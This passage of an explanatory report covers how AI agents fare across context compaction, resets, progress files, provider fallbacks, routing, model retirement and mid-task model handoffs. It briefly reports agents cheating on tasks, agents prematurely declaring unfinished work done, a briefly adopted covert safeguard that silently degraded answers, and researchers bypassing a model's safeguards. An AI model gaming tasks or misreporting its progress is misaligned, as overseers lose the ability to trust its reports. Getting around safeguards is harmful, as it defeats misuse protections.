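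An operator who watched only the results would not have noticed that the agents had forgotten the rules. For the two models with windows of about a million tokens, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, scores did not measurably differ between compaction at 160,000 tokens and at 380,000, although GPT-5.4 went through at least 15 compactions per run at the lower setting. However, the older GPT-5.3-Codex's score on replicating research papers fell from about 0.60 to 0.38. Salle and colleagues' explanation is that an agent can recover its progress by rereading its own files, whereas the rules exist only in the conversation. They did not find that forgetting the rules caused cheating, because in their runs the cheating began before the first compaction.

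The same team extracted 269 instructions from 44 real programming sessions, all given by users before a compaction. The next summary preserved 81% of them. It lost only 6% of the descriptions of what to build, but 36% of the instructions about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone.

This is far better than the 17% average that Wang and colleagues report for constraints they planted in long conversations. Their summarisers were mostly small open models, and many of the conversations were other people's chats stitched together, in which one stray instruction would hardly look important. But on 126 constraints that occurred naturally in bug reports, no summariser kept more than 28.6%. For a good recent programming agent, 81% is probably more realistic. Even then, more than a third of the prohibitions are lost, possibly in a single compaction.

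Wording a rule strictly or repeating it makes it slightly more likely to survive a summary, but storing it separately from the summary works much better. Wang and colleagues used a small model to read only the user's messages and copy any constraints into a separate list, which they attached after each compaction. This preserved between 90% and 95% of the constraints. Claude Code users can do something similar by putting the rule in the project's main instruction file, which is reloaded after each compaction. Both methods put the rule back in the model's context, but the model may still ignore it.

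### When a fresh start helps

Losing the record is sometimes an advantage. In a post on harness design, Anthropic describes "context anxiety" in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which tended to finish its work too early as it approached its perceived context limit. Compaction did not fix this, because it continued the same conversation in a shorter form. A reset did, by clearing the context completely and giving a new agent a structured handover. Resets made the harness more complicated, used extra tokens and added some delay.

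The evidence is an engineer's account without figures, and it concerns an old model. Claude Opus 4.5 no longer showed the behaviour, so Anthropic stopped using the resets, which had become "dead weight". But a reset also clears old mistakes from the conversation, and Sinha and colleagues found that these can cause new mistakes in models that do not reason first. If an agent has spent fifty steps on a wrong theory of a bug, its successor may do better without reading that theory. The successor would still need to know that the attempted fix had failed, or it might try the same fix again.

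Unlike a crash, a reset can also be scheduled for a moment when the current piece of work is finished and the tests pass, so there is little to reconstruct. By contrast, the worst interruption point KC and Budathoki found was just after a first response to a failed test. A Qwen successor with only the files needed a median of 122 events at that point. It could see the edit but not the failure that had prompted it.

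### Progress files and tests

The leading laboratories now publish routines for work that spans many sessions. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* begins with two failures that the company's engineers saw when Opus 4.5 had to build a large web application. The agent tried to do too much at once and ran out of context in the middle of a feature, so in the next session it had to guess what had happened. Later in the project, an agent starting a new session saw how much already worked and declared the job done.

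Anthropic addressed this by using the first session only for preparation. The agent writes a progress file, a script that starts the application, and a list of more than 200 features, all marked as failing. In each later session, the agent works on a small part, updates the progress file and leaves the code in a state that another developer could build on. AI Engineer (2026), in a write-up of a talk on the method, adds that the list has flags recording whether each feature passes its tests. The agent in a new session can then see what is unfinished without relying on an earlier session's assessment of its own work.

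Tests record what works only for the cases they cover. *Long-running Claude for scientific computing* (Mishra-Sharma, 2026) describes how Claude Opus 4.6 spent several days writing a program that predicts the afterglow of the Big Bang. Claude continuously compared its results with those of an established program, but for a while it tested only one set of physical parameters, so a pass revealed little about the rest of the range.

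A test also can't record why the agent abandoned an approach, so Mishra-Sharma used a progress file that worked like lab notes. One sample entry records that a method for solving equations was unsuitable and gives the replacement. Without such entries, later sessions repeat the same failed approaches. The agent also had instructions to run the tests and then save its work to the project's version history after every meaningful step. An earlier version of the post, Anthropic's *Long-Running Claude for Scientific Research* (2026), also recommends an "orientation protocol", which means telling each new session to read the current status and next steps before it writes any code.

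OpenAI's *Using PLANS.md for multi-hour problem solving* (2025) describes a single plan document that holds most of this. The plan must be complete enough for a newcomer to restart the work with only the plan and the current files. It contains a dated checklist of progress, a log of decisions with the reason for each, and a section for surprises. If the agent stops in the middle of a step, it must divide the step into what is done and what remains. Steps should be safe to repeat, and risky ones need a way to retry or roll back. OpenAI reports that a very similar document helped Codex work for more than seven hours from one prompt.

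Neither company has published a controlled comparison of these routines with simpler ones. The nearest evidence comes from Salle and colleagues, who saved the whole conversation to a file before each compaction and told the agent where to find it. This didn't improve any model's score, and GPT-5.3-Codex did worse on research papers. Having the history on disk seems to help little, so if progress files help, it is probably because they are short and the agent has to read them in every session.

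These routines all come from programming and scientific computing, where a program can check much of the work. No test can establish whether the owner of an inbox has approved a deletion. An agent that might lose its session while deleting emails would need a written list of the ones its owner had approved for deletion, and would have to keep any email not on the list.

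## When can the model, or the system around it, change during a task?

Before a planned reset, the model can finish its notes. It often can't do this before being replaced by another model, because the company that supplies the model may decide when the change happens. The company can also change the instructions, settings or servers around the model while keeping the model itself the same.

### Who decides, and who finds out

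| Cause | Who decides | Is the user told? | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new choice in the model menu | The user | The user made the choice | Until the user changes it |
| Automatic routing | The provider, often message by message | Sometimes only on asking | Often one message |
| A usage limit | The provider, under the user's plan | ChatGPT shows the reset time when it is available | Until the allowance resets or the user picks another model |
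| Failover when a model is overloaded | Whoever runs the harness | Only if the harness reports it | As long as the harness is set to wait |
| Safety fallback | The provider's classifier, if fallback is on | Yes, by a notice or in the response | In Claude's apps, the rest of the conversation; through the API, about an hour |
| A repointed alias | The provider | By announcement, but the name stays the same | Until the next repointing |
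| Retirement | The provider | In advance, usually by months | Permanently |
| Withdrawal | The provider or a government | Perhaps only on the day | Nobody knows at the time |

Operators often set up failover themselves. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Refusals and fallback* explains that its automatic fallback responds only to safety refusals. If a model is overloaded, the API returns an error. An operator can write a harness that then sends the request to another model, and the harness's settings determine when the work goes back to the first one. The user can't tell which model answered unless the harness also records it.

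### The misuse that safety fallback guards against

Anthropic's safety fallback is the best-documented of these causes. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, it judged that the model could make cyberattacks much easier and cheaper and might help well-resourced groups with dangerous biological research. It therefore runs classifiers, smaller AI systems that look for signs of misuse and stop the main model from answering. The classifiers also look for distillation, which means using Claude's outputs to train a competing model, and for a narrow set of tasks involved in building frontier AI models.

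An agent doing legitimate work can lose its model partway through a task, because harmful and useful work can look very similar. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. Anthropic therefore also blocks a margin of requests that are probably harmless, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that this margin was much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

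Text that the user didn't write can also trigger a fallback. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, web search results and its memory. In a long task, most of that text arrives through tools. An agent tidying a company's servers could trigger a fallback by opening an old security report hours after the user's last message.

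The subject of the flagged request determines which model takes over. The table combines information from that page and Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*.

| Model in use | Offensive cybersecurity | Dual-use biology | Building frontier AI models | Extracting the model's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Opus 5 | Blocked |
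| Opus 5.5 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Opus 5 | Blocked |
| Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 | No fallback | No fallback | Blocked |

A single task could pass through three models. A Fable 5.2 session that falls back to Opus 5 over a toxicology question could then move to Opus 4.8 if a later step resembles a network attack.

### What happens during a fallback

Developers who build their own agents reach Claude through Anthropic's API, the interface programs use to send requests. Fallback happens there only if the developer has configured it. Otherwise, a flagged request gets a refusal, usually with a category such as "cyber" or "bio". Anthropic warns that a refusal counts as a successful response, so monitoring that looks for errors will miss it. Refusals can also make evaluation results misleading. *Fallbacks*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), notes that a test run ended by a refusal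 typically scores zero, just as if the model had failed the task.

If the developer has configured a fallback, the API retries the request on either the model Anthropic recommends for the category or up to three models the developer has named. The response gives the name of the model that answered, and a marker in its content shows where the output switches from one model to the next.

The classifier can stop a reply partway through. Suppose it does so after an agent on Fable 5.1 has reasoned about a problem, written a sentence to the user and asked the harness to run a command. If the developer is streaming the reply, which means receiving it piece by piece, Opus 4.8 gets the sentence and continues from there, but it does not get the reasoning or the command request. Without streaming, the API leaves out the whole partial reply and Opus answers without it.

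On the next turn, the harness has to drop any reasoning and any requests for its own tools that came before the marker. It keeps the text, and it keeps calls to tools on Anthropic's servers if their results have arrived. The harness should not have carried out the dropped requests, since Anthropic tells developers to treat a partial reply as incomplete and discard it. But a harness that runs commands as they stream in could carry out an action and then delete the request from the record.

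The new model also doesn't receive the reasoning from earlier in the task. Only Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 can read Fable 5.1's reasoning, so the API removes it when the request goes to an Opus model. The visible messages, completed tool calls and their results remain.

For about an hour after a fallback, the API sends later requests in that conversation straight to the model that answered. This avoids paying for attempts that the classifier would probably stop again. The routing is only "best-effort", and Anthropic tells developers that the API may try the original model again at any time, so an agent that works all afternoon may switch back and forth between the two. The marker appears only where a model declined, not when a request goes straight to the fallback model. An operator therefore has to check the model's name in each response to find every step that Opus took.

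The fallback setting doesn't apply to model calls that the agent's tools make. If a tool starts a helper agent without setting a fallback for it, the helper may stop at a refusal while the main agent continues on Opus.

These rules have changed since the launch. In the June 2026 version of Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, developers had to name the fallback models themselves, and the one-hour memory did not apply to streamed requests. Fallback may now work differently for a harness written for that version.

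In Claude's apps, including Claude Code, fallback is on by default. The user sees a notice, and a label on the answer names the model that wrote it. The conversation then stays on the less capable model until the user switches back, with no one-hour limit. Switching back may not last, because the flagged text is still in the conversation and can trigger the classifier again. If the user turns automatic switching off, Anthropic pauses the conversation at a flagged request. An unattended job then waits until somebody returns, which its owner may or may not want.

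### How often it happens

At launch, Anthropic reported that Fable 5 fell back in under 5% of sessions, and it appears not to have published an overall rate since. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that a retrained biology classifier had reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. Most of the reduction was in everyday health questions, education and clinical work. Requests involving virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger fallbacks, and Anthropic says Fable 5 is not yet usable for professional biology research.

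In cybersecurity, by contrast, Anthropic added a classifier at the end of June that flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic acknowledged this but gave no rate. The 5% figure is therefore out of date, since the two changes affect it in opposite directions.

### A safeguard that users could not see

For the first days after the launch, one of Fable 5's safeguards involved no fallback. When a classifier flagged work on frontier AI models, Fable 5 would keep answering but less effectively, according to a passage from the original system card (Anthropic's safety document for the model) reproduced by Willison (2026). The methods included altering the prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity and making small changes to its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. These measures would "not be visible to the user".

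*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Anthropic expected the limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Researchers objected that they could receive a deliberately weakened answer without knowing it, and Anthropic reversed the policy the day after launch. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that a visible safeguard takes longer to make robust because people can probe it for weaknesses, while a hidden one can be narrower and ready sooner. Anthropic called its choice "the wrong tradeoff" and said that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8.

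WinBuzzer (2026) is probably mistaken in describing the hidden safeguard as a way of degrading answers to suspected distillation. Anthropic's original passage contrasts the hidden measures with those for distillation, and the launch announcement says that distillation attempts would fall back to Opus 4.8 with a notice. Both safeguards concern competitors who build AI models, which may explain the confusion. A casual reader can't settle the matter from the current documents, because Anthropic rewrote the passage. An 11 June entry in the changelog of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) records that the company had updated the safeguard and its description.

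The hidden version affected few people, but in a long task it would have been harder to deal with than a fallback. The record would have shown the same model name at every step, so someone investigating a weak result would have had no reason to suspect a change.

### Routing at OpenAI

OpenAI has also switched models without telling users, though its more recent safety checks mostly cause delays. In September 2025 it tested a system in ChatGPT that moved sensitive or emotional messages to a different model. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that the switch was temporary and applied to one message at a time, and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked. The Decoder pointed out that users who didn't ask received no notice.

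OpenAI rerouted traffic that looked like risky cybersecurity work from its programming model GPT-5.3-Codex to the less capable GPT-5.2. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* says that API request logs showed which model had responded, while notices in Codex itself first appeared in a test version of its command-line program. The check applied to accounts rather than single requests. Affected users could regain the stronger model by joining a programme that verifies their identity, so the change might outlast the task for those who did not join.

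With GPT-5.6, a flagged request instead waits for an additional check. If the check finds the answer safe, the same model continues its reply; otherwise the user sees a message that the content can't be shown. While waiting, the user may be able to choose to retry on GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster but weaker model. OpenAI states that Codex will not "silently switch models through this control". After many flagged requests, the checks may apply to every request the account sends to the stronger GPT-5.6 models, on any subject, for no fixed period. OpenAI's later *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* also covers ChatGPT.

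The same approach continues with GPT-6 Astra. Notebookcheck reports that the model's checks can mistake harmless work for misuse and slow it down. On the API, OpenAI may temporarily limit access to a model while it reviews suspicious activity, according to its *Cybersecurity checks*. A delay disrupts an agent much less than a change of model does, provided the harness waits. A harness with a short time limit might give up and try another model, causing the substitution that OpenAI's check had avoided.

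ChatGPT also changes models for reasons unrelated to safety. A setting lets it switch from its quick "Instant" mode to the slower "Thinking" mode when a question seems difficult. When subscribers to the $200 Pro plan reach their weekly limit for GPT-6 Pro, ChatGPT automatically switches them to GPT-5.6 Thinking at medium effort, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*. Heavy use triggers this switch, so it is more likely late in a large project than at the start.

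### New models behind old names

An alias is a name that the provider can point at a newer model, while a pinned version names one fixed release. The "Latest" option in ChatGPT is an alias. When The Decoder described the menu in early 2026, "Latest" meant GPT-5.4. By late November it meant GPT-6.2 at most levels of effort, although the Pro option still used GPT-6 Pro. Users who had selected GPT-5.6 Sol kept it. Somebody who returned to a months-old project under "Latest" would have been using a different model without having changed the setting.

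A pinned version protects a task only until the provider retires it. OpenAI divides its API models into active, deprecated and shut down. A deprecated model works until its published shutdown date, and OpenAI notifies affected customers by email and in the documentation. For example, OpenAI's *Deprecations* shows that on 2 June 2026 the company gave six months' notice that several image models would shut down on 1 December.

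Some models get much less notice. According to *OpenAI API Shutdown Dates 2026*, a third-party guide, OpenAI promises at least three months for specialised variants such as those for Codex, but as little as two weeks for models labelled as previews, and it can shorten these periods for safety or legal reasons. Even two weeks is longer than almost any single agent run, so retirement is more of a problem for work that stops and restarts over months, or for an agent set up long ago that nobody now looks after.

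Hosts handle a model's retirement differently. On OpenAI's own API, a request for a retired version returns an error, according to a Private DevOps guide to one round of shutdowns. Microsoft's Azure, which also sells OpenAI's models, has a separate retirement schedule and may replace a retiring version automatically. The tracker *OpenAI API Changes & Updates* lists automatic upgrades for standard GPT-4o deployments from 9 March 2026, three weeks before that version's retirement. An error stops the work, but the operator can see that something has changed. After an automatic upgrade, the agent keeps running on a model that its operator may never have tested.

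A model can also become unavailable without notice. On 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5 launched, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

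The government was responding to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic argued that weaker models could find the same flaws, so a recall wasn't justified. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that the restrictions ended on 30 June. Access to Fable 5 returned the next day on Anthropic's own services, but customers of Amazon, Google and Microsoft waited longer.

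Because the order took effect immediately, no agent could have finished its current step and written a handover note. Operators who waited out the 19 days got Fable 5 back with the stricter cybersecurity classifier, so a programming project that resumed on 1 July was more likely to fall back to Opus 4.8 than it had been in June.

### Three changes to Claude Code in spring 2026

In March and April 2026, Claude Code users complained that Claude had got worse. Anthropic traced the complaints to three separate changes in the software around the model. One was a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning after a session had been idle for an hour. The model behind the API was unaffected, and the model name shown on screen was correct throughout.

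Anthropic made the first change on 4 March, when it lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. At high effort, the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. In tests, medium effort made the model slightly less capable but much faster on most tasks. Anthropic announced this in the program and let users choose a higher setting, but most kept the default. After complaints, the company restored high effort on 7 April.

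The bug began on 26 March, in the middle of this period, and affected the same two models until 10 April. It made the agent forgetful and also changed the start of each prompt, so it no longer matched the cache. Anthropic believes this is why some users also reported that their usage allowance was running out too fast.

The third change was a system prompt instruction to use no more than 25 words between tool calls and normally no more than 100 in a final answer. Anthropic added it when it released Opus 4.7 on 16 April, because that model tended to write at length. The instruction also applied to Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Anthropic later removed lines of the prompt one at a time to measure the effect of each, and one evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus models. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

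Between 4 March and 20 April, only 10 to 16 April was therefore free of all three changes. Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a broad but inconsistent decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March but could not at first tell the complaints apart from the usual variation in feedback.

Testing failed to stop the three changes for different reasons. Tests showed a small loss from lower effort, which Anthropic wrongly judged acceptable in exchange for speed. The length limit passed several weeks of internal testing because it didn't harm results on any of the original evaluations. The 3% drop appeared only when Anthropic ran a broader set.

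The reasoning bug was harder to find because automated tests rarely leave a session idle for an hour. Two unrelated experiments also obscured it. One ran only on Anthropic's internal servers. The other changed how the program displayed reasoning and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers failed to reproduce it even when they tried the public version. Anthropic later ran its automatic reviewer on the faulty code. With access to all the relevant code, Opus 4.7 found the bug, but Opus 4.6 did not.

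Anthropic promised that more of its staff would use the exact public version, and that it would run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every system prompt change. Changes that might make the model less capable would also get a trial period and a gradual release. These measures should catch another length limit, but they would help less with a fault that appears only after hours of work or an overnight pause, unless some of the evaluations last that long.

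The postmortem also contains the sentence "We never intentionally degrade our models". Less than two months later, Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a safeguard designed to give weaker answers to some AI researchers. The April statement addressed complaints of a general decline, and the safeguard was narrow, but an operator would be unwise to treat such an assurance as permanent.

### The same model on different servers

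The computers that run a model can introduce errors even when the model, prompt and settings stay the same. In September 2025, Anthropic published an account of three such faults from that summer. One sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for a longer context window. At first this affected 0.8% of the model's requests, but after a routine change to how Anthropic distributed traffic, the share reached 16% in the worst hour of 31 August. Follow-up requests tended to go to the same type of server, so one user might get a series of poor answers while another noticed nothing. About 30% of people who used Claude Code during the period had at least one message misrouted. Another fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions.

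Open-weight models add another source of variation, because any company can download and run them. In August 2025, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on a range of hosts, using problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. Several hosts scored 93.3%, but Amazon scored 83.3%, Microsoft's Azure scored 80%, and a host that sells compressed versions of models scored 36.7%. Azure scored lower because it was running older software that ignored the request for high reasoning effort. Competition problems are a poor test of an agent's work, in which a garbled tool call can do more damage than a wrong sum. That autumn, Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, released software to compare other hosts' tool calls with its own.

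Some services send each request to whichever host is cheapest or available, so two consecutive steps of a task can run on different hosts under the same model name. The difference between 93.3% and 80% is as large as many differences between models.

Closed models vary less in this respect because fewer companies run them, but the safeguards around them can still differ. When Anthropic relaxed Fable 5's biology classifier on 6 August 2026, it updated its own apps and platform first, with Amazon, Google and Microsoft to follow. Until they did, Fable 5 could answer a question about a lab result on one service, while the same question caused a fallback or a refusal on another. UK AISI warns that its testing software ignores the automatic fallback setting on the Amazon, Google and Microsoft services. An evaluation that continues on Opus through Anthropic's API may therefore end in a refusal on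 one of those services.

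## What happens to the work when a different model continues it?

After a fallback, the incoming model has to continue a history it did not write. Whether that harms the work depends partly on what the result is compared with. If a weak model starts a job and a strong one finishes it, the result may be worse than if the strong model had done everything, but better than if the weak one had carried on. The first comparison is useful to someone choosing a model before the job starts, and the second to someone deciding halfway through whether to allow a change. Researchers mostly compare the result with the incoming model working alone, so their headline figures can make a change look worse, or better, than it would be for an operator in the middle of a task.

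### A change at the last turn of a conversation

Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, tested the smallest possible change, in which one model wrote every turn of a conversation except the last and another wrote the last. They tried all 72 ordered pairs of different models from a set of nine, drawn from several companies, with 200 conversations on each of two benchmarks.

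In the first benchmark, CoQA, a model answers ten questions about a passage, and later questions may depend on earlier answers. The score measures how well the words of the last answer match a reference answer. In Multi-IF, each of three turns adds instructions that a program can check, such as a length limit or a required keyword, and the conversation succeeds only if it satisfies all of them.

The switch effect is the difference between the mixed conversation and one that the incoming model wrote alone:

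$$\Delta_{A\to B} = \mathbb{E}_e\left[s_{A\to B}(e) - s_{B\to B}(e)\right]$$

Here *s* is the score on conversation *e*, *A* is the outgoing model, and *B* is the incoming model. A positive value means *B* did better with *A*'s history than with its own.

On Multi-IF, the effects ranged from 7.6 points worse, when Claude Haiku 4.5 took over from GPT-5 nano, to 13.1 points better, when GPT-5 nano took over from Claude Sonnet 4.5. On CoQA, they stayed within about 4.5 points in either direction. Of the 72 pairs, 18 differed significantly from the baseline on Multi-IF and 16 on CoQA, at the 95% level. If changing models had no effect, about 3.6 of the 72 tests on each benchmark would still look significant by chance. Most of the significant effects are therefore probably real, although the tests are not independent, because all eight results for an incoming model share one baseline.

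Many of the model changes improved scores, including 16 of the 18 with significant effects on Multi-IF and 9 of the 16 on CoQA. The Multi-IF gains somewhat overstate the benefit, because the score also reflects how well the outgoing model followed the earlier instructions. When GPT-5 nano takes over from Sonnet, for example, its score partly reflects Sonnet's work.

Switching among the three GPT-5 variants changed CoQA scores by at most 1.3 points. Khraishi and colleagues suggest that handoffs are smoother within a model family because its models share conventions. But on Multi-IF, GPT-5 nano gained about 10 points when it continued from a history written by either of the larger variants. GPT-5.2 scored 4.5 points worse after GPT-5 mini, though that loss was significant only at the 90% level. An operator therefore can't assume that switching between one company's models is harmless.

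Whether a switch counts as a loss depends on the baseline. The largest loss Khraishi and colleagues measured on CoQA came when DeepSeek v3.2 took over from GPT-5 nano. It scored 73.0, compared with 77.4 when it continued from its own history. But GPT-5 nano alone scored 68.9, so replacing it before the last question would have raised the score by about 4 points.

The researchers could predict roughly 70% of the variation between pairs of models by adding two numbers: how much the outgoing model's histories help or harm other models, and how much the incoming model gains or loses from other models' histories. The first number was fairly consistent across the two benchmarks (a correlation of about 0.6), but the second was not (about 0.2). A model that copes well with inherited conversations on one kind of task may therefore cope badly on another, so an operator would have to test it on the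 actual work.

These were short chats with low reasoning effort, no tools and no files. An agent that takes over a programming task after forty steps has much more to misread.

### Changing models in the middle of a programming task

*The Handoff Tax* (Ganz, Nacson and colleagues at Amazon Web Services, 2026) reports the largest experiment so far, with 58,000 agent runs on the 500 bug reports of SWE-bench Verified. The experiment paired a cheap, weak model with an expensive, strong one: Claude Haiku 4.5 with Claude Opus 4.7, and GPT-5.6 Luna with GPT-5.6 Sol. In both pairs, each model took over unfinished work from the other.

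The change came at one of seven points. The starting model, working alone, had ended its run on 5% of tasks of that difficulty by the earliest point and on half of them by the latest. The incoming model always kept the edited files. It also received either the full trajectory, a summary by the outgoing model, a summary that it wrote itself, or only the original task and a note that another agent had worked on it. Ganz and colleagues counted only tasks that were still running at the change and measured each model alone on the same tasks, which makes the comparison fair but gives slightly different baselines for each direction.

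The table leaves out the incoming model's own summaries, which mostly did about as well as the outgoing model's or slightly worse.

| | Claude: solved | Claude: cost per task | GPT: solved | GPT: cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Weak to strong** | | | | |
| Weak model alone | 60.7% | $0.40 | 58.7% | $0.06 |
| Strong model alone | 79.2% | $0.72 | 83.7% | $0.47 |
| Abandon the attempt, restart with the strong model | 79.2% | $0.90 | 83.7% | $0.51 |
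| Change, full trajectory | 69.2% | $1.61 | 67.5% | $0.36 |
| Change, summary by outgoing model | 71.8% | $0.75 | 68.8% | $0.27 |
| Change, files only | 72.4% | $0.81 | 79.7% | $0.50 |
| **Strong to weak** | | | | |
| Weak model alone | 54.6% | $0.41 | 63.6% | $0.05 |
| Strong model alone | 75.8% | $0.85 | 85.8% | $0.47 |
| Change, full trajectory | 65.6% | $0.51 | 81.0% | $0.41 |
| Change, summary by outgoing model | 66.8% | $0.52 | 79.8% | $0.43 |
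| Change, files only | 60.9% | $0.59 | 75.4% | $0.43 |

To compare the pairs, the researchers use quality recovery, the share of the strong model's advantage that a mixed run achieves:

$$\text{Quality recovery} = \frac{R - R_{\text{low}}}{R_{\text{high}} - R_{\text{low}}}$$

*R* is the success rate of the mixed run, and the other two terms are the success rates of the weak and strong models alone. When Opus took over from Haiku with the full trajectory, this gives (69.2 − 60.7) / (79.2 − 60.7), or 46%. Ganz and colleagues report 47% because they calculate the figure at each of the seven points and then average the results. They report 36% for the GPT pair.

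A strong model that continues from a weaker model's full record loses more than half of its advantage. In the Claude pair, this also cost more than twice as much as having Opus do the whole job, because Opus had to process Haiku's long record at Opus's prices on every step. Each step after the change cost 2.2 times as much as it did with a summary. Discarding Haiku's work and restarting with Opus would have been cheaper and more successful. Ganz and colleagues calculated the restart figures by adding the cost of the abandoned work to that of an ordinary Opus run. This is reasonable here because a code repository can be restored to its original state, but an agent that has already emailed a company's customers cannot restart in this way.

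Switching from Haiku to Opus still beat letting Haiku continue by 8.5 points. Quality recovery was 57% for early switches and 39% for later ones. Telling Opus that a different model had done the earlier work raised the success rate only a little, from 69.3% to 70.5%, on a slightly different set of tasks.

The inherited trajectory helped when a weaker model took over from a stronger one. Haiku solved 65.6% of tasks when it could read what Opus had done, but 60.9% when it had only Opus's files. The GPT pair showed the same pattern. A weak model apparently benefits from a strong model's reasoning as well as from its edits.

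However, switching to a weaker model lowered performance by 10.2 points in the Claude pair and 4.8 in the GPT pair, compared with letting the strong model finish. This is the comparison closest to a safety fallback. Later switches lowered performance slightly less than earlier ones in the Claude pair (9.3 points against 11.3) but slightly more in the GPT pair (5.8 against 3.7).

The evidence is fairly solid that the effect of dropping the record reverses depending on whether the stronger or weaker model takes over. When the strong model took over, dropping the record raised success by 3.1 points in the Claude pair (95% interval 1.3 to 5.0) and 12.2 points in the GPT pair (9.2 to 15.4). When the weak model took over, dropping it lowered success by about 5 points in both pairs. But the team ran each task only once in each condition, so the intervals reflect variation between tasks but not between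 repeated attempts at the same task.

### Conversations and searches give different results

Ganz and colleagues also tested 535 tasks from the *Lost in Conversation* benchmark, in which the user reveals the requirements one turn at a time, whereas a bug report contains them all from the start. Moving from Haiku to Opus with the full history recovered 86% of Opus's advantage, while moving from Opus to Haiku retained only 31%. No model can solve these tasks until the last requirement arrives, so it matters more which model finishes.

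They also tested the GPT pair on 200 questions from BrowseComp, which require long web searches. When the strong model took over the weak one's search, it recovered 95.8% of its advantage. Perhaps a page the weak model found is just as useful to its successor, whereas a bad theory about a bug is not. Switching still cost more than starting again with the strong model. When the weak model took over instead, it kept 56.7% of the strong one's advantage and most of the savings.

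The researchers did not test summarizing or dropping the history on these two benchmarks, so it is unknown whether the advice to discard a weak model's record applies outside programming. It may well be bad advice for a search, because the record contains the evidence.

### When can a weaker model take over?

*AgentBaton* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examines when in a task a weaker model can take over without spoiling the work. The weaker model was Qwen 3.8 27B, which is small enough to run on a good workstation. Working alone, it solved only 29.2% of the 113 long programming tasks in DeepSWE.

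Qwen did far better when a strong model had started the work. When Kimi K3 did the first 45% of its usual run and Qwen finished the task, the success rate was 72.6%, compared with 73.5% for Kimi alone, and the cost was 61.5% lower. GLM-5.3 could hand over after 30% of its run with no loss of accuracy, while GPT-5.6 Sol needed to do about 60%.

Starting with Qwen was usually a bad idea, as in the Amazon experiment. When Kimi took over with the full record after 75% of Qwen's run, the pair solved 37.2% of the tasks. Putting the record in a log file that Kimi could search raised this to 50.4%, which was still much worse than Kimi alone but better than Qwen alone. When GPT-5.6 Sol inherited Qwen's record at the same stage, the cost was $8.84 per task, compared with $5.32 when it worked alone, even with Qwen's share counted as free. Among the few exceptions, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 both did slightly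 better on DeepSWE than they did alone when they took over with a log file after 30% of Qwen's run, but this saved only 6% and 7% of the cost, respectively.

To find out what made a handoff work, Li and colleagues examined tasks that Qwen failed when it took over at one point but solved when it took over at the next. They identified three signs that a task is ready:

- There is a substantial piece of work, such as a program that runs or a required file. A plan is not enough.
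- Somebody or something has tested or inspected it, and the result says something useful about the task.
- The remaining work is narrow, such as repairing a known fault, checking the result or preparing the final output.

The model that takes over can succeed even if the test result it inherits is bad. In one task, GLM-5.3 had to write a program that compresses a file. When Qwen took over after 30% of GLM's run, GLM had written an encoder whose output crashed the decompressor, and Qwen failed. When Qwen took over after 45%, the encoder was still broken, but GLM had traced the fault to how the encoder handled the sign of a number. Qwen rewrote the encoder and succeeded.

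The team trained a small model, called AgentBaton, to recognise these signs after every step. Across 11 pairs of models and two benchmarks, it reduced costs by 65.9% on average. In 12 of the 22 combinations, accuracy either improved or fell by less than 5% of its original value. It fell by more in the other ten. On DeepSWE, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate dropped from 68.1% to 60.2% when Qwen took over. The average also overstates the saving for anyone who pays for the computer that runs Qwen. When the weaker model was GPT-5.6 Luna, a pay-per-use model, costs on DeepSWE still fell by 67% to 74%.

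A few results look too good to take at face value. Claude Opus 5 alone solved 67.3% of the DeepSWE tasks and Luna alone solved 60.2%, but Opus followed by Luna solved 76.1%. Luna may have caught problems that Opus missed when it took over the last part of the work. But the gain over Opus is only ten tasks out of 113, and Li and colleagues report two scores for GLM-5.3 working alone at maximum effort on this benchmark, 61.1% and 69.0%. Chance or a small difference in the set-up can apparently change a score by almost as much as the best handoff did.

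The models were poor at deciding when to hand over. When instructed to do so once the three signs were present, Kimi K3 never handed over in 113 tasks, GLM-5.3 did six times, and GPT-5.6 Sol did every time. A fixed rule is also hard to set, because AgentBaton handed over, on average, between 27% and 41% of the way through DeepSWE tasks but between 56% and 69% of the way through the more varied command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench.

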